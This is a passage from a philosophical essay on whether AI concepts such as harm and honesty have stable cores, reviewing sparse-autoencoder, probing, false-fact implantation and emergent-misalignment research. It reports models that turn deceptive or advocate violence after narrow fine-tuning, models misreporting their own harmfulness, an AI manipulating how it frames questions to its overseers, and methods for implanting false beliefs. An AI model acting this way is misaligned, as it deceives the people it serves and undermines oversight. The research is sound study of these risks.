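Reflection is also risky. Carlsmith notes that an AI committed to honesty might reflect on that commitment, decide it was misguided, and start deceiving people. A protected core would block good arguments for revision as well as this bad one. People would also endorse different conclusions after reflection, and philosophy has no experimental results to show who is right. It may even be unclear whether the concept has stayed the same. Carlsmith observes that when two philosophers apply a concept differently, we can't always tell whether they started with different concepts or extended the same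 one differently.

He doesn't think an AI's concepts have to match ours exactly. An AI with a slightly different concept of honesty could still be honest in every case that matters, particularly if it isn't trying to be as honest as possible. The concept only has to withstand as much optimisation as the AI applies to it. This view is more optimistic than Armstrong's, and it seems right for an AI that consults its concept of harm while doing ordinary medical work. It is less reassuring about an AI that searches thousands of possible treatments for the one that scores lowest on harm, because that search could easily find a case where the AI's concept and ours differ.

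The two approaches suit different parts of a goal. Carlsmith points out that it takes no sophisticated philosophy to recognise many of the worst things an AI could do, such as killing people or lying about its motives. A hospital could protect a few claims that such acts are harmful and let the AI revise its other views about harm by reflection. To change the protected claims, the hospital could use something like Booth's second kind of input and require the committee's actual approval. If the AI could instead change them whenever it judged that people would approve on reflection, it would control its own protected core. But even actual approval is a weak safeguard if the AI can choose how to put the question to the committee.

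## Whether language models have separable cores for value concepts

A hospital can protect the core of HARM only if it can find that core inside the AI. A medical AI today would probably run on a language model, which learns the word "harm" by predicting text rather than from a list of inferences someone wrote. HARM would have a separable core in such a model only if a few inferences stayed in place while the model's other beliefs about harm changed. The experiments so far weren't designed to look for this, but work on how models represent concepts, and on how further training changes them, gives some indirect evidence.

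### Word meaning as nearness to other words

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks what picture of meaning language models embody. Grindrod claims only that this picture is worth studying, not that it is right about human language.

The simplest example is Word2vec, an older program that learns to guess a missing word from the words around it. It has one hidden layer, typically of about 300 units. The strengths of a word's connections to those units form a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. After training, words that occur in similar surroundings have nearby points, and such words usually have similar meanings. The program learns only from how words occur together, without any contact with the things they refer to, such as cats or harms.

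Grindrod takes this to be a form of holism, because a word's meaning consists in its relations to many or all other words. The exact position of a word's point doesn't matter, so two programs could use spaces with different numbers of dimensions and capture the meaning of "harm" equally well if it had the same nearest neighbours in both. Grindrod and colleagues gave this answer to Fodor and Lepore's complaint about similarity. Modern language models also adjust each word's point to fit the surrounding text, so "harm" has a different point in every sentence. But nearness still reflects similarity of meaning, so Grindrod thinks the argument for holism applies to these models too.

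There is some evidence that these relations are stable. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model Llama 3 70B descriptions paired with words, then asked it for the word that matched a new description. It answered correctly about 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. They also measured how similar its representations of the different concepts were to one another. The pattern of similarities after 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the pattern after 120, so the relations among the concepts changed little when the prompt changed. But most of these concepts were of everyday objects, and a new prompt is a much smaller change than a year of medical reading.

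Nearness also seems a poor guide to whether an AI's goal has changed. "Harm" and "benefit" can both fill the gap in many sentences, such as "this drug may ___ the patient", so their points could be quite close. A small movement from one towards the other might therefore matter much more than a large movement elsewhere.

### Features as parts of meanings

Some recent research on the internals of language models suggests a picture that molecularists might prefer. A single unit in a language model rarely responds to just one kind of thing. The model represents more features than it has units, so each feature is a pattern across many units, and the patterns overlap. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the activity of one layer of the model. The autoencoder's middle layer is very wide, but training penalises it for using many units at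 once, so it learns to rebuild the activity from a few units at a time. People can often tell what a given unit responds to. In an autoencoder trained on the activity of Anthropic's model Claude, one unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers forced the corresponding feature to be very active, Claude identified itself as the bridge.

Perhaps a word's meaning is a combination of features. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view. "King" might combine *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. Given the sentence "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove *dangerous* from "lion" and add *cuddly*. If this view were true of HARM, the hospital could look for features such as *badly off* and *reason against*, and check that they were still part of the concept after the fever discovery.

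One argument for the view is that the autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity from features, so the features must be parts of that activity. Grindrod answers with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and we could recombine them to rebuild many words. But the columns would be parts of the words' printed shapes, not of their meanings.

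Fodor's "residuum problem" is another difficulty. If the meaning of "red" consists of *colour* and something else, removing *colour* should leave a meaning behind. But whatever distinguishes red from other colours already seems to guarantee that a red thing is coloured. Features make the problem worse because they come in degrees, and it is hard to see what "king" would mean with half as much *royal*. Grindrod leaves this problem open, and grants that degrees might also be an advantage, since they could explain why philosophers have found so few definitions.

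Grindrod's main objection comes from looking at actual features. In *Moby-Dick*, the narrator speaks of growing grim. When a small language model processes the word "growing" in that sentence, only four features are noticeably active:

| What the feature responds to | Activity, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| forms of the word "grow" | 45% |
| first-person words and the passage of time | 15% |
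| words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| verbs that involve parts of the body | 8% |

The features capture the word's role in the sentence quite well, but they don't break its meaning into simpler parts. The first feature contributes the most, and it is a feature for growing. Similarly, we would learn nothing about the core of HARM by finding that its main component was a feature for harm. Grindrod deliberately chose an unusually clean example, the kind most likely to support the composition view.

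Random samples of features look even less like a list of basic meanings, with features for salt, air conditioning systems and a keyword in computer code. Larger autoencoders don't help, because they find more specific features. Some now have up to 34 million features, far more than there are words. The penalty for using many units also distorts the results. An autoencoder may learn one feature for the name "Lily" and another for women's names except "Lily", so that only one of them has to be active at a time. Or it may replace five features for circles, squares, red, blue and green with six for red circles, blue squares and so on. An autoencoder trained on the medical AI might likewise have one feature for harm from drug D and another for all other harm. This would look like a gap in the AI's concept of harm, but it might only be an effect of the penalty.

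Grindrod concludes that features are further items with their own meanings, in the same network of similarities as words, rather than parts of word meanings. Holism therefore still holds, provided we can count the features. But a continuous space always has another direction between any two, so it has infinitely many, and a network can't have a separate node for each. Grindrod replies that most directions aren't meaningful features, because we shouldn't expect to find one halfway between salt and air conditioning.

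This is a good argument against treating features as definitions, but a weaker one against molecularism. A molecularist can accept that CHASE has no parts and still claim that its inferences to and from TRY TO CATCH are constitutive. Similarly, a few of the links between HARM and other concepts might be constitutive even if every concept in the model lies at some distance from every other. To find out, we would need to know what the model infers, but most feature labels only describe what activates the features.

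### Representations of moral concepts

Other researchers look for particular moral concepts with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained six probes, for contrasts such as care and harm, fairness and cheating, and loyalty and betrayal. Each probe picks out a direction in the model's space. The average cosine between two directions was 0.26. It would be close to 1 if the models had only a general detector for moral matters, and 0 if they kept the contrasts entirely separate. So the models' representation of harm partly overlaps with those of cheating and betrayal, but is clearly distinct from them.

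*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found another division, between identifying the standard behind a judgment and judging something good or bad. With a few examples in the prompt, all 14 models in the study could classify judgments as concerning morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or knowledge. Their answers matched those of human annotators for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% by chance. But the components that produced the judgment "good" or "bad" did not distinguish among the five standards. This is roughly what we would expect if GOOD is a thin concept that doesn't specify which standard applies. It is also mildly encouraging for a molecularist, because it suggests that models can represent an evaluation separately from its subject matter.

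Probes show what information a model contains, but not which inferences it must make to have a concept. The model's categories may also differ somewhat from ours. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used 251,334 human judgments to build a scale of how typical different actions are of harm, betrayal and other moral categories. It found that language models preserve this human categorization only weakly.

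### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would reject the question of what "harm" means to a model. They argue that words have meanings on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the right kind of intentions. Suppose that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She has said something false, even if everyone who hears her thinks of cricket. They extend the argument to unambiguous words. Conventions give words their meanings, but a speaker's intentions settle which conventions apply, such as whether "boot" is a word of British or Canadian English.

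They also reject the reply that conceptual roles could determine content instead. Inferences alone may fit many different interpretations. If the medical AI writes "the discharge was late" and infers that a bed was occupied for longer than planned, it seems to mean a patient leaving hospital and not fluid leaving a wound, but this reading relies on BED and PATIENT already having contents.

The premise about intentions is very controversial, since on some accounts having an internal state with the right causal powers is enough to have a desire. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the hospital still wants to know which outcomes the AI will try to prevent next year, whether or not the AI's sentences literally mean anything.

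### Defining a concept and using it

One could test for a core by asking a model for a definition. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this works better for people. People usually misunderstand haiku in only a few ways, so someone who defines the term correctly can almost certainly recognise one. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that they understand. Mancoridis and colleagues call it "potemkin understanding" when a model passes a test that would demonstrate understanding in a person but doesn't understand the concept.

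"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong, which is a failure score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a poem that didn't follow it, and then correctly reported that the words didn't rhyme.

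A second experiment tested whether the models had simply learned slightly different concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it which it had produced. If a model's concept is unusual but consistent, its answer should match what it was asked to produce. GPT-4o's answers failed to match in about 32% of cases, but the reasoning model o3-mini's did so in fewer than 2%. These models are now old, and the difference between them suggests the problem isn't inherent in language models.

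For a molecularist, these results show why it isn't enough to test which inferences a model can state, since it may not be disposed to make them. The medical AI might write an excellent paragraph on the counterfactual account of harm and never use that account when choosing a dose. But the failures don't prove that a model lacks a concept's core, since people who know what a prime number is sometimes misclassify 91 as prime.

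None of the 32 concepts was a moral one. *CORDA* (2026) comes closer by giving models an explicit order of moral priorities and testing whether they apply it to dilemmas about harm. Some models could state the relevant priority but did not follow it. They followed it more often when the harm was indirect, as in pulling a lever, than when it was more direct, as in a case about transplants. When told to minimize total harm, some models instead avoided causing direct harm themselves.

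*CORDA* suggests that safety training may have taught these models to avoid anything that looks like directly harming someone, and that this habit can override the instructions. Their behaviour could therefore reflect what they are trained to do about harm rather than what they count as harm, so it doesn't show that they misunderstand "least total harm". Similarly, a doctor who refuses to kill one patient to save five may still know which option involves less harm.

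### What else changes when a model learns a false fact

The fever case raises the separate question of which inferences change when a model gains a belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in language models, including the claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods. The first asserts the fact in the prompt, and the second makes small, targeted edits to the model's parameters. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model further on about 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

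They then tested whether the false belief affected related inferences:

- **Tasks.** They asked the model to write code for a smart oven.
- **Consequences.** They asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning the baking temperature.
- **Estimates.** They asked for a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at the temperatures people use.

Prompting and document training both changed the answers to such questions, but targeted editing usually didn't. Some effects extended to distantly related topics. For example, a model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

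The methods differed more when someone challenged the belief. Models given the belief only in a prompt often abandoned it in a debate with another model, while models trained on documents usually defended it. More time to reason made little difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a hybrid method that trains a model to treat facts in its prompt as true. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but models still abandoned them under pressure more easily than beliefs from document training.

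The spread of a false belief is compatible with molecularism. A model that changes its oven code and its maintenance budget may have the same concept of a cake as before, just as the medical AI may have the same concept of harm when it changes its advice about fever. A strict holist would call each of these a change of content, and the experiments can't settle which view is right because Slocum and colleagues measured only what changed. The invented documents also came from detailed descriptions of a world where the fact was true, including some of its implications. The training may therefore have taught some of the related claims directly, so we can't treat all of the spread as evidence of how the model's beliefs depend on one another.

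The method would help researchers look for a core. They could train one copy of the medical AI to believe that moderate fevers help patients, and another to believe that harm has nothing to do with how well or badly someone fares. If the first copy changed only its judgments about fever, while the second became erratic about falls, infections and wrong doses, that would be evidence that the two inferences play different roles. But the result might only show that the second belief has more connections to other beliefs, which a moderate holist could accept.

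Resistance to training wouldn't identify the core either. The beliefs that Slocum and colleagues found hardest to replace were basic facts about the world. After document training, their model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when they asked it to criticise a text. This seems to be because the inverse square law is deeply entrenched, not because having the concept of gravity requires believing it. Slocum and colleagues tested only factual beliefs and mention beliefs about values as a subject for further work.

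### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Further training can also change a model's behavior in areas the training didn't cover. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o only on insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. If a few thousand examples of insecure code can have this effect, perhaps a model's value concepts have no separable cores, and a change in one place alters them all.

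In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect and also produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after the training, and found ten features that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the retrained models made them behave better. Training a misaligned model on about 200 harmless examples suppressed the misbehaviour.

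Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation with similar effects in four open models. The web pages that best matched these features were often stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the models have started to play a different character, which doesn't require any change in their concepts, just as an actor can play a murderer without changing his concept of murder.

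The effect also varies a great deal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early avoided it in most cases. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and abuse. Their score is the increase in a behaviour divided by the largest increase possible. If a model deceives people in 20% of its answers before the training and 60% afterwards, its score is (60 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for the most affected model to 0.001 for the least. (The training may have reached less of the least affected model because of its unusual design, and the most affected one also became less capable.)

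They also compared pairs of retrained models that were equally misaligned by the usual test, the overall rate of misaligned answers. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' scores for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. One model barely changed overall but became much more deceptive. So the training doesn't simply reverse everything a model has learned about good and bad. Behaviour related to HONEST can change without a matching change in behaviour related to HARMFUL, though this doesn't show that the two concepts have separate cores.

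Asking misaligned models about harm helps show whether the content of HARM has changed. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions and then retrained them on the right ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' actual harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the first training and fell to 0.43 after the retraining. Their ratings of their own harmfulness rose from near zero to 0.62 and then fell to 0.14.

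This is fairly good evidence that "harmful" kept its content. If the training had made the word stop applying to dangerous advice, the models would have had no reason to rate themselves as more harmful. They might have been playing a villain who boasts of being harmful, but such a villain has to use the word in its ordinary sense. When Vaugrante and colleagues asked the misaligned trivia models what they would prefer to do, the models also usually chose the harmful option, even when its description said that it would accept or increase harm.

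These choices cast some doubt on one of the three candidates for the core of HARM, the inference from "this would harm someone" to "there is a reason against it". The models seem to have the concept and to choose harm anyway. A molecularist could reply that the models still draw the inference but act against it, as some people do. But if further tests showed that they no longer drew it, yet still classified harms as everyone else does, it would be hard to maintain that the inference is part of the concept's core.

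Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a more complicated pattern. They trained six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on different kinds of bad examples, then showed each copy descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled more.

| Training examples | Chose the misaligned AI | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten runs |
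|---|---|---|
| risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| security advice | 0% | 97% |
| legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The last three copies behaved badly but described themselves as good. Another test makes it less likely that their concepts had changed so that they no longer counted their own behaviour as harmful. Weckauff and colleagues showed each copy one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The copy trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. It probably could still tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and seems to have been wrong about its own behaviour rather than about what counts as harmful.

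Weckauff and colleagues also found one possible sign of a change in content. The retrained models underestimated how harmful the worst answers were and overestimated how harmful the safe ones were, even when the answers came from other models. A model might do this because it had come to treat bad advice as normal, or because it was unsure and gave ratings near the middle of the scale. Weckauff and colleagues are rightly cautious about interpreting the result.

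Evidence from inside a model also suggests that its representations survive retraining. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found a direction in Llama 3.3 70B that makes its answers more honest. Training on risky financial advice lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%. Steering the retrained model along the direction found in the original model raised the score to between 75% and 79%, so the direction still made answers more honest after the training. We would expect this result if training had changed how the model acts without changing its concept HONEST, although a direction that controls honest behaviour isn't necessarily that concept.

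None of this is content drift, even if some contents did change, because the developers changed the models by training them rather than by giving them evidence. A hospital could test for a change of content by asking the AI, before and after training, whether other people's actions were harmful, including difficult cases such as the two nurses. If its answers stayed the same while its own conduct got worse, the most likely explanation would be a change of motivation.

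### What developers write about value words

Developers also try to influence a model's values by describing them in words. Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic writes that by "good" and "ethical" it means whatever people ordinarily mean by those words. It leaves open whether ordinary ethical talk refers to anything objective. But it uses "safe" in a more technical sense, which mainly concerns not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI.

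The constitution is much more specific about honesty than about harm. It rules out white lies and attempts to mislead people with technically true statements. This settles some cases that the ordinary concept of honesty leaves open, such as the AI that tells a patient with a poor prognosis that many people recover. For harm, the constitution gives considerations to weigh instead of a definition. These include how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, and whether it would happen anyway. The comparison with what would otherwise have happened is therefore one consideration among several, not a test of whether something is a harm.

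The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec take a similar approach. They explain that a model can mislead people by withholding important information as well as by making false statements. For harm, they rely on lists of especially serious kinds, such as helping to make biological weapons, and on examples of good and bad answers.

So both companies come closer to writing down a core for HONEST than for HARM, and Anthropic leaves GOOD to ordinary usage. That is sensible because so many definitions of harm have failed, and it fits Carlsmith's proposal that AIs should extend human concepts as people would on reflection. It also means that the content of a model's goals may depend on how people use these words, just as the content of Burge's patient's beliefs depends on how others use "arthritis". The more specific rules are easier to test, but a model's ability to recite them does little to show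 that it applies them. A developer would need to see what the model tells a patient who asks about a poor prognosis.
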